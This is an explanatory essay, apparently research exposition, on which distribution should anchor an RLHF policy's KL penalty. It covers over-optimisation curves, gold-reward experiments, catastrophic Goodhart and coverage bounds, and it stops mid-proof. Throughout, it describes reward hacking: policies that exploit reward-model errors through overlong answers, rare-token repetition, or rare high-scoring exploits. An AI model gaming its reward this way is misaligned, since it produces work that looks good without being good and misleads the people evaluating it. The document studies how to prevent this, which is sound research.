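# Which distribution should anchor a policy trained against a learned reward: the initial model or the reward model's training data?

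## What is an anchor, and which distributions can serve as one?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human judgements of quality. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers ask people to compare answers, fit a reward model to those comparisons, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model only approximates what people want, and enough training against it makes the answers worse. Developers therefore usually keep the language model close to a reference distribution over answers, called the anchor. The most common anchor is the language model as it was before RLHF, but other distributions can also serve as one.

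### From comparisons to a learned reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic procedure into three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, then optimise the first model against the reward model. The best-known early example is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers (supervised fine-tuning). The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model on these rankings, which covered 33,000 prompts. Finally, they trained the fine-tuned model against the reward model's score on 31,000 prompts without human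 labels.

In that last step, the language model is called the policy. Given a prompt x, the policy π assigns a probability π(y|x) to every response y. Training repeats a loop in which the policy generates a batch of responses (rollouts), the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that also limits how much the policy can change in one update.

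The reward model usually rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a numerical reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring response y_w to response y_l depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of zero gives a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three points gives 95%. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the labelled pairs. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred response one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores the preferred response one point lower.

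This loss depends only on differences between scores, so the score has no natural zero. It also includes only responses in the dataset, so it doesn't fix the score of a response unlike any that the annotators compared. That score depends on how the network generalises.

### Over-optimisation

The learned reward, which many papers call the proxy reward, is the reward model's score. The true reward is what the learned reward is meant to approximate. Over-optimisation is the stage of training when the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

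Over-optimisation is easiest to see where the true reward is known, as in Atari games, where the game's own score can serve as the true reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's learned reward rose over time while its game score fell sharply. In language models, Lambert describes symptoms including long, confident, unhelpful answers and repetitions of rare tokens that happen to raise the learned reward. He also distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimised policy improves at what the reward model measures, even on new prompts, but the measure itself is flawed.

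### Measuring departure from an anchor

To hold a policy near an anchor, developers need a number for how far it has gone. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the two distributions' probabilities:

KL(π ‖ anchor) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / anchor(y|x) ).

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The model before training gives them probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and the trained policy gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. Response A contributes 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) = −0.235, response B contributes 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1) = 0.555, and response C contributes nothing because its probability has not changed. The divergence is therefore 0.32 nats. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping them gives 0.24 nats. It is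 infinite if the policy can produce a response to which the anchor gives zero probability.

Real prompts have too many possible responses to compute such a sum, so developers sample responses from the policy and average their log-ratios. Because a language model generates one token at a time, the log-ratio of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. In the usual training objective, developers subtract λ times the average log-ratio from the learned reward, where λ is the penalty strength.

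Best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, gives a sense of scale. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute the divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original model as log n − (n − 1)/n. By this formula, picking the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of about 6 nats, and picking the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

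### Experiments with a gold reward model

Over-optimisation is expensive to study with people because every point on the curve needs new human ratings. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the gold score first rose and then fell.

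The idea is older than the name. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used a classifier of positive and negative Amazon reviews as a mock labeller before turning to human ones. Researchers still use the idea, with larger models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model of 70 billion parameters.

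This set-up is a good measure of the damage done when a learned reward departs from the source of its labels, but it leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work, and give the example of annotators who choose an option that only appears to match their intent. They also warn that reward models may correlate with one another. If the gold model and the small model make the same error, a policy that exploits it will score well on both.

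Human labels are messier too. When Ziegler and colleagues each chose the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. They agreed with their hired labellers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Aouad and colleagues tested noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, and the overall pattern of their results held. But that noise was random around the gold score, and a bias shared by all annotators, such as a liking for confident prose, would not average out in the same way.

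A cheaper check uses real human data. In a 2022 experiment that Lambert describes, Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one and graded it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. This check is closer to human judgement than a gold model is, but it would miss a bias shared by all the annotators, because both halves would contain it.

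### Three candidate anchors

The initial model, π_0, is the language model at the start of reinforcement learning, usually just after supervised fine-tuning. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) also allows the pretrained base model. Developers keep a frozen copy and can use it to compute the probability of any response, so this anchor requires little beyond the memory and computation for a second model.

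The behaviour policy, written π_D, is the distribution of the responses in the reward model's training data. It is appealing as an anchor because the loss above trains the reward model only on these responses. It is harder to use, because a dataset is a finite list and gives no probability for a response that is not on it, so someone has to fit a model to the list first. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this by giving the reward model two outputs, one for the score and one that predicts the next token as it would appear in the reward data.

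The sampling policy, written π_old, is the recent copy of the policy that generated the current batch of rollouts, and it can lag slightly behind the policy in training. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) lists the trained, reference and sampled policies as separate models that must all be in use at once. In its system, the sampled policy is three steps behind. Gao and colleagues point out that PPO implicitly penalizes departure from this copy. The penalty controls how fast the policy changes but sets no fixed limit on how far it goes in total, because the anchor is updated as well. Gao and colleagues note, however, that the penalty does make divergence from the initial model grow much more slowly. A reference reset, which periodically replaces the anchor with the current policy, is a compromise between a frozen anchor and one that is always recent.

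The literature uses the term "behaviour policy" in two senses. In offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed log of past actions, it means whatever produced the log. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it this way in describing methods that keep a learned policy close to the behaviour in a dataset. Dai and colleagues took the term from offline reinforcement learning and applied it to the source of the reward data. Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, the behaviour policy is the one that generates the rollouts for the current update, which in RLHF is π_old. The term is ambiguous in RLHF because there are two sets of data, the labelled comparisons and the unlabelled rollouts, each produced by a policy. Here it always means the source of the reward data, π_D.

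### When the initial model and the reward data coincide

In the simplest pipeline, π_0 and π_D are the same distribution. Developers sample responses from the initial model, have people compare them, train the reward model on the comparisons, and then start reinforcement learning from that same initial model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF this way. Ziegler and colleagues followed this pipeline in their offline experiments. They drew four continuations per prompt from their initial model, asked people to pick the best, fitted the reward model once, and penalised the policy's KL divergence from the same initial model.

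Their online experiments show the opposite case. The starting point was the same, but they kept sampling new responses from the policy during training, sent these to labellers, and retrained the reward model 19 more times on everything collected so far. The reward data became a mixture of responses from the initial model and from a series of later policies, while the KL penalty was still measured against the initial model. InstructGPT falls between the two. Ouyang and colleagues report that most of their comparisons came from supervised policies and some from policies already trained with PPO.

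The initial model's distribution can also differ from the reward model's training data without repeated rounds of training. A public preference dataset may contain responses from many models but none from the one a developer is about to train. Or a team may keep an older reward model and start from a newer checkpoint, which may write things that the reward model's training data never contained.

The literature does not make entirely clear how often this happens. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) defends the KL penalty by arguing that reward models typically train on the reference model's outputs. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, say the data comes from earlier or mixed behaviour policies, and call diverse mixtures standard practice. Yet they too use a single symbol for the reference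 model and the policy that supplied the reward data, which simplifies the mathematics but assumes that the two are the same.

The gold-reward experiments have the same gap. Aouad and colleagues sampled every labelled response from one fixed model and measured divergence from that model. Gao and colleagues labelled pairs of the policy's own responses, presumably before any reinforcement learning, since they needed the labels to train the reward models. In both cases, a policy that moves away from the initial model also moves away from the reward data, so we can't determine from the curves which of the two does the harm.

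Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for their KL penalty, and two of them favor different anchors when π_0 and π_D differ. One was to keep the policy where the reward model is valid, which is a reason to stay near π_D. Another, for their style tasks, was to keep the text coherent and on topic. Their labellers judged only style, so coherence had to come from the initial model, which is a reason to stay near π_0.

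The three-response example shows how much the choice of anchor can matter. Suppose the reward data consist of 50% A, 49% B and 1% C. One policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 50%, 40% and 10%, and another with 50%, 10% and 40%. Both are 0.32 nats from the initial model, which gave B and C equal probability. Measured from the reward data, the first is 0.15 nats away and the second 1.32, because the second often produces a response that the annotators hardly saw. A KL penalty toward π_0 is therefore the same for both policies, even though an error in the reward model's score for C would affect the second more.

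Developers must choose how to limit the policy's departure from the anchor, as well as which anchor to use. A KL penalty penalizes every shift in probability away from the anchor, even a shift from A to B, both of which the annotators saw often. A support constraint forbids only what the anchor makes impossible or nearly so. With π_D as the anchor, it could rule out C and still let the policy move all its probability to B. Published comparisons often change both the anchor and the form of the limit, so a better result may be due to either.

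## What does a KL penalty toward the initial model achieve?

The usual way to limit the policy is a KL penalty toward the initial model. Developers look for the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_0),

where the average runs over prompts x and over responses y that the policy itself writes. A larger λ holds the policy nearer to π_0, and λ = 0 removes the anchor. The penalty has two jobs. It is meant to keep the policy on responses that the reward model can judge, and to preserve what the initial model could already do. Only the job of protecting the reward model depends on where the reward data came from.

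### The penalty on each token

A training program scores one response at a time, so Ziegler and colleagues trained the policy on a modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · log( π(y|x) / π_0(y|x) ).

Since this log-ratio is a sum over tokens, the program can charge each token separately. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives, the reward model's score arrives at the end of the response, and the token in position t costs

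λ · ( log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_0(y_t | x, y_<t) ),

where y_<t stands for the tokens before it. Suppose the policy gave its next token a probability of 60% and the initial model would have given it 20%. The log-ratio is log 3, or 1.10, and with λ = 0.1 the token costs 0.11 points of reward. A token that the policy has made less probable than before, but happens to write anyway, earns a small bonus. Only the average over the policy's responses is guaranteed not to fall below zero.

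Because the KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, the penalty is large when the policy often writes something that π_0 almost never would, and much smaller when the policy stops writing something that π_0 often wrote. For example, if a policy drops responses that make up half of π_0's probability and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, its KL divergence from π_0 is only log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The penalty is therefore better at preventing strange responses than at preventing a loss of variety.

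### The best policy under the penalty

The objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, leaving x out of the notation, it is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) · [ r(y) − λ log( π(y) / π_0(y) ) ].

Since r(y) equals λ log e^(r(y)/λ), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −λ Σ_y π(y) · log( π(y) / ( π_0(y) e^(r(y)/λ) ) ).

The terms π_0(y) e^(r(y)/λ) do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

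π*(y) = π_0(y) e^(r(y)/λ) / Z.

The objective then becomes

J(π) = λ log Z − λ KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π, so the best policy is the one that minimizes the divergence, which is zero when π = π*. This policy is the initial model with each response's probability reweighted by the exponential of its learned reward divided by λ. If one response's learned reward is one point higher than another's, the reweighting multiplies its odds relative to the other by e^(1/λ), which is 2.7 at λ = 1 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1. A response with zero probability under π_0 also has zero probability under π*, whatever its learned reward.

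Training can stop well short of this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum in their mock sentiment task and found a significant gap between it and the trained policy after two million training continuations. More training largely closed the gap.

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets the formula as Bayesian inference, with the initial model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Under this interpretation, the goal of training is a distribution over responses rather than one best response. Without the penalty, the optimal policy could write the highest-scoring response every time.

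The three-response example from the previous section shows how an error in the reward model affects the formula's result. The initial model gives A, B and C probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. Suppose the true reward is 1 for B and 0 for A and C, and the reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a 2.

| λ | A | B | C | KL from π_0 (nats) | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
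| untrained | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 65% | 13% | 22% | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 44% | 15% | 41% | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 11% | 78% | 1.39 | 1.67 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.3% | 2% | 98% | 2.19 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

As λ falls, the learned reward keeps rising, while the true reward rises a little and then collapses. A well-chosen λ stops the policy near the peak of the true reward. But no λ can shift the policy toward B rather than C, because the initial model gave both the same probability and the penalty distinguishes responses only by that probability.

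### How the penalty entered RLHF

The penalty predates RLHF for language models and was first used without a learned reward model. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small neural network on melodies, then improved it by reinforcement learning with hand-written rules of music theory, using a frozen copy of the network as the anchor. They wanted to retain what the network had learned from data and keep its output varied while the rules corrected particular faults. They also saw the penalty as protection against a bad reward, since hand-written rewards "cannot be fully trusted", but there was no reward-model training data for the policy to stray from.

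In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) collected conversations between people and more than 40 chat models, and computed rewards from signs such as the user's sentiment. They trained a policy on this fixed set of conversations, with a KL penalty toward a pre-trained model. They split the penalty into a log π_0 term, which rewards words that are realistic and likely to occur in the data, where the value estimates are reliable, and a −log π term, which rewards variety.

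In the same paper, Jaques and colleagues proposed an early alternative to a single initial model: when many models had produced the log, average them into one anchor, possibly weighting each by its share of the data. This is close to anchoring on the behaviour policy. They also gave a practical reason not to fit an anchor to the log alone. A log of human conversations is small, so a model pre-trained on much more text gives better probability estimates.

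Ziegler and colleagues then combined the penalty with a reward model trained on human comparisons. They found that runs with the same λ could end at quite different divergences, so for some experiments they set a target divergence and adjusted λ during training. They raised λ when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% per step. The targets were 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 nats for vivid description.

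*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) computed the KL penalty relative to the supervised model and gave two reasons for it. The penalty encourages exploration and deters the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps outputs from becoming too different from those the reward model was trained on. InstructGPT adopted this design. According to *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token, again relative to the supervised model, to reduce over-optimisation.

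### Protecting the reward model and preserving the initial model

A KL penalty toward the initial model keeps the policy near the reward model's training data only to the extent that the initial model's outputs resemble that data. When other models wrote the data, the reward model may never have been accurate on the initial model's outputs, so even a KL divergence of zero doesn't guarantee accurate rewards.

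The fluency, variety and earlier skills that a KL penalty is meant to preserve are properties of π_0, regardless of who wrote the reward data. Lambert describes a 2026 study in which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal fine-tuned models on new tasks by several methods and measured how much worse the models became at old ones. The decline in performance closely tracked the divergence between the initial and trained models (R² = 0.96), even though they measured the divergence only on prompts from the new task. This shows that distance from π_0 matters for reasons unrelated to a reward model. It doesn't show that the usual penalty is the best remedy, because they measured the divergence in the opposite direction from that penalty, averaging over the initial model's responses.

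A KL penalty toward the initial model may help preserve variety in the policy's outputs. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) considered using the previous reinforcement-learned model as both the starting point and the anchor for each round of training, but rejected this because the policies were losing variety. At one point the model strongly favoured summaries that opened with a character's name followed by "reflects". Each round instead started from the latest supervised model and used it as the anchor.

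The KL penalty alone was not enough for InstructGPT. According to Lambert, Ouyang and colleagues added ordinary pre-training text to the training objective to fix drops in performance on public language benchmarks. One likely reason is that the penalty is computed only on the prompts used for reinforcement learning, so it doesn't directly penalize changes in the model's behavior on other text.

The penalty also preserves the initial model's faults. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that with a KL penalty, a policy near its optimum must give up some of the penalised reward to make bad outputs rarer. This is because any move away from π* lowers J by λ times the divergence from π*, and π* gives some probability to everything that π_0 could write. The reduction is small for rare faults. Removing responses that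 π* writes 1% of the time lowers J by about 0.01λ.

### Gao and colleagues: the penalty as early stopping

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from the gold-reward experiments of Gao and colleagues. They plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the initial model, and fitted one curve for each method of optimisation:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
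reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

In both formulas, α describes the early gains and β the damage that grows with distance. The peak is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, one value of α worked for every reward model size, while β fell smoothly as reward models grew.

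They think the gold reward falls mainly because the reward model is scoring answers outside the distribution it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that length is good, and a policy can then keep lengthening its answers past the point where this helps. Under the simple noise models they analysed, random noise in the scores makes the gold reward grow more slowly than the learned reward but never makes it drop.

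Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero for most of these runs. In a separate experiment, with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, they varied the penalty's strength, λ. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from π_0. Runs with different λ followed the same curve, and a stronger penalty made them settle at an earlier point on it. They compare this to early stopping, in which developers end training before the gold reward starts to fall.

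At a given divergence from the initial model, the penalty raised the learned reward but not the gold reward, so the gap between them grew. PPO's implicit penalty, which acts on departure from the sampling policy, seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit one, and Gao and colleagues say they do not know why.

They also warn that the result on penalty strength may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. It comes from one family of models with mostly default PPO settings. Even if the result holds generally, a penalty is still useful because it can hold a run at a chosen distance from the initial model while training continues, which early stopping cannot do. In this experiment, however, the penalty did not produce a better policy at that distance.

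Their results also show that divergence is a limited measure, since reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. A policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, which adds divergence without doing good or harm, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. A KL limit that is safe for one algorithm may therefore be wrong for another.

### What later work confirmed and revised

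The rise and fall also appears without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao's reinforcement-learning curve to such policies, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence is better for the general shape than for the logarithm in the formula.

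Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation, but no clean law for the size of the effect. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their model each possible response has an independent reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the policy cannot gain more than

σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where K is the permitted divergence from π_0, M the number of comparisons, and p the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Each part of the minimum has its own explanation. A policy within K nats of π_0 can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K). And M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the policy cannot do better than pick the best of those that suit the prompt. A response that nobody compared is, as far as the data can tell, merely average.

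Increasing the divergence beyond about log(pM) therefore brings no more true reward. This limit grows very slowly with data. If p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles it, from about 7 nats to 14, and raises the achievable gain by a factor of only 1.4.

Aouad and colleagues varied M from 600 to 300,000 and found that the best gold reward closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, log M fit almost as well (R² = 0.990, against 0.992 for the square root), and the two fits differed clearly only for the larger reward models. They selected or reweighted up to 8,192 responses per prompt from a fixed model and trained no policy, so their experiments don't show whether the law holds when a policy diverges from the initial model through reinforcement learning.

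Other work bears on whether λ does more than determine where to stop. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), tuning λ raised the gold reward that PPO reached, but a corrected reward model raised it further, both at a given divergence and at the best point of the run. Ackermann and colleagues found that lowering λ during training beat a fixed λ but not reference resets. Both results fit Gao's picture fairly well, since a better λ finds a better point on the curve, while getting above the curve takes a different reward model or anchor.

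### When a small divergence permits a large error

All these curves describe particular reward models. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a small divergence from π_0 does not guarantee good results for every kind of error a reward model might have.

The learned reward equals the true reward plus an error. The effect of a KL penalty depends on how often the initial model's responses have extreme errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a threshold t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, so very large values are rare but not vanishingly rare.

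Suppose a policy copies the initial model except that it writes responses with a learned reward above t more often, raising their total probability from q to α. For small α, its divergence from the initial model is roughly α · log(α/q). If t is 10,000 and α is one in a thousand, the change adds at least 10 points to the average learned reward. With a heavy tail, q = 1/t², the initial model writes such responses only once in 100 million times, yet the divergence is only about 0.01 nats. With a light tail, q = e^(−t), the divergence is about 10 nats. With the heavy tail, the policy can also raise t and lower α in proportion, which keeps the gain and drives the divergence toward zero.

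This policy behaves like the initial model in 999 responses out of 1,000. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a small divergence barely changes its average, even though the learned reward can grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The closed-form optimum fails in the same case because the sum Z is infinite for every λ, so no best policy exists.

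They also prove a more hopeful result, that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper bound. But they concede that independence doesn't seem to hold in practice. For example, a reward model that overrates length makes errors that depend on the kind of answer.

Kwa and colleagues tested two real reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on random text, and also tested the larger one on text from a chat model. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case on random text. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. The best one was so improbable under the chat model that writing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These results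 are reassuring for these two models, but the tests measured the whole learned reward and could not isolate its error.

The theorem shows that bad policies exist close to the anchor, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed λ, the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together. They are more worried about a fixed target for the divergence, which Ziegler and colleagues used. Once a policy reaches that target, making its rare exploits more extreme may raise the learned reward more than improving its ordinary answers would. The catastrophe can't happen if the reward is bounded.

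The proof applies to any anchor under which the learned reward is heavy-tailed, whether that anchor is the initial model or the behaviour policy π_D. Anchoring to π_D would help if extreme errors were rarer among the responses used to train the reward model. This seems plausible, but Kwa and colleagues did not test it.

### Who keeps the penalty now

Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still use a KL penalty toward a reference model, usually the instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint. Many other forms of regularisation have appeared in one model generation and disappeared in the next.

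The case for a KL penalty toward the initial model is weaker when a program checks the answers, as with math problems that have known solutions or code that must pass tests. There is no reward model in this setting, so the policy can't drift away from a reward model's training data, and the only remaining reason for the penalty is to preserve the initial model's behavior. A decision to drop the penalty here is therefore poor evidence about whether to drop it when the reward is learned.

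Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the initial model is right 1% of the time, and λ is 0.04, a value that *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites as common for this kind of training. A policy that always answers correctly, with the correct answers in their original proportions, is 4.6 nats from π_0. Its penalty is 0.18, while its expected reward rises by 0.99, so the penalty barely discourages the policy from being right. It does favour keeping the initial model's variety of correct answers, and the closed-form optimum preserves their proportions. At λ = 0, a policy that repeats one correct answer scores just as well, and as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the objective then has no connection to the initial model and leaves room for catastrophic forgetting.

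Developers can try to keep that variety by other means. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the company Mistral, found a direct bonus for varied output unstable. With the same setting, variety fell in training on mathematics alone and grew too much once code was added. The team also tried a KL term anchored to a moving average of the model's own weights, but found it simpler to manually adjust the upper clipping bound, which limits how much one update can raise a token's probability.

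Reinforcement learning may also need less help preserving the initial model's behavior than other methods do. Shenfeld and colleagues found that, among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach ones close to the initial model. Lambert attributes this to training on the policy's own responses, and notes that it happens even without an explicit penalty.

A uniform KL penalty can also hinder training, because it holds the policy to the initial model's predictions even where those were guesses. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) trained models to add numbers and tested them on numbers of various lengths. A modified penalty that was weaker on tokens the pre-trained model had been unsure about outperformed the standard one.

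Some recipes keep a KL penalty but change its anchor, which also changes its purpose. DeepSeekMath introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each response against others to the same prompt, and measured the penalty from a reference such as the supervised model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used GRPO as a baseline for models trained from scratch, which had no useful initial model, so it measured the penalty from the sampling policy instead. Without the penalty, GRPO collapsed when rewards were rare and came only at the end, and its error rose during training. In that experiment, the penalty served to keep the policy near the rollouts it was learning from, rather than near the reward model's training data or the initial model's skills.

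## Why should the reward model's training data set the limit?

A reward model fitted to comparisons is accurate only on average, and only on responses like the ones people compared. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, state this as a bound, assuming that people choose as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts and that the reward model can represent the true reward. For two responses drawn from the source of the training data, the average squared error in the learned gap between their rewards shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, so four times as much data halves the typical error. The bound gives no useful guarantee for responses that the source rarely produces.

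This is the basic argument for measuring the limit from the behaviour policy, π_D. Huang and colleagues assume that the initial model wrote the labelled responses, so their formulas have a single reference policy. That policy matters to the argument only as the source of the data, so the formulas below use π_D in its place.

### How much of the accuracy carries over to a new policy

Let e(y) be the reward model's error on response y, and let ε be its root-mean-square error over responses from π_D. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares, limits the average error on the policy's own responses:

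Σ_y π(y) |e(y)| = Σ_y π_D(y) · (π(y)/π_D(y)) · |e(y)| ≤ ε √C(π), where C(π) = Σ_y π(y)² / π_D(y).

The coverage coefficient C(π) is the average, over the policy's responses, of the ratio of each response's probability under π to its probability under π_D. It equals 1 when the two distributions are the same, and C(π) − 1 is the chi-squared divergence of π from π_D, written χ²(π ‖ π_D).

In the three-response example, the reward data are 50% A, 49% B and 1% C, and the reward model overrates C by 2 points, so its root-mean-square error over the reward data is 0.2. The policy that writes A, B and C with probabilities 50%, 40% and 10% has a coverage coefficient of 1.8, which limits its average error to at most 0.27. Its actual average error is 0.20. For the policy with probabilities 50%, 10% and 40%, the coefficient is 16.5, the limit is 0.81 and the actual error is 0.80. Both policies have a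 KL divergence of 0.32 nats from the initial model.

A limit measured from the initial model, π_0, can still protect the reward model, but the guarantee may be weaker. If π_0 makes no response more than M times as probable as π_D does, then the coverage coefficient is at most M times the same quantity measured from π_0. When the two distributions are the same, M is 1 and the guarantee is no weaker. In the example, M is 10 because the initial model writes C ten times as often as it appears in the reward data.

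### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so even a very large ratio adds little to it. Suppose the reward model is wrong only about a set of responses that π_D produces 1% of the time. A policy within 1 nat of π_D can produce them up to 36% of the time, and a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 1 can produce them up to 11% of the time. If π_D produces them only once in a million responses, the KL limit still allows 9.5%, while the chi-squared limit allows 0.1%.

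More data therefore adds little safety under a KL limit. As the reward model's faults become rarer, the share of the policy's outputs that can have them falls only with the logarithm of their rarity under a KL limit, but with the square root under a chi-squared limit. A KL limit does control the average error if we also make an assumption about the tails of the errors, as Aouad and colleagues did by assuming that rewards are normally distributed. The chi-squared bound requires only the average squared error, which can be estimated from the training data.

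### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on the same idea. Earlier definitions did not clearly specify which rewards count as reasonable proxies for the true one. If the learned reward were the true reward with its sign reversed, optimising it would make things worse, but nobody would call it a hacked proxy. Requiring the two rewards to differ by at most a constant everywhere is too strict, since real proxies can be wildly wrong about behaviour their designers never considered.

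Laidlaw and colleagues instead ask how well the rewards agree on the behaviour of some base policy, b. Standardise each reward under b by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and write z for the learned reward after this step and z* for the true one. The learned reward is a correlated proxy if

ρ = E_b[ z(y) · z*(y) ]

is greater than zero. (They write this correlation as r, a letter that here already stands for the learned reward.) Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than b.

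The definition doesn't specify which base policy b to use. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the base should be the typical behaviour the designer imagined for a hand-written reward, and the policy whose outputs people annotated for a learned reward. They support this with a lemma that if the average squared error under b is at most a fraction δ of the true reward's variance, then the correlation ρ is at least 1 − δ. In the example, the squared error over the reward model's training data is 16% of the variance, so ρ must be at least 0.84, and its actual value is 0.92. Over the initial model's responses, the same reward model's squared error is 4.4 times the variance, so the lemma guarantees nothing, and ρ is only 0.36.

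The lemma applies better to least-squares regression than to the usual reward model, because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't change when a constant is added to all of a prompt's scores. These shifts don't harm training, but they lower the correlation across prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average score before computing the correlation would remove them.

### The guarantee and its proof

Let G be the rise in the average learned reward when one moves from b to π, in standard deviations under b, and let G* be the same for the true reward. For any policy π that never writes what b never writes, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

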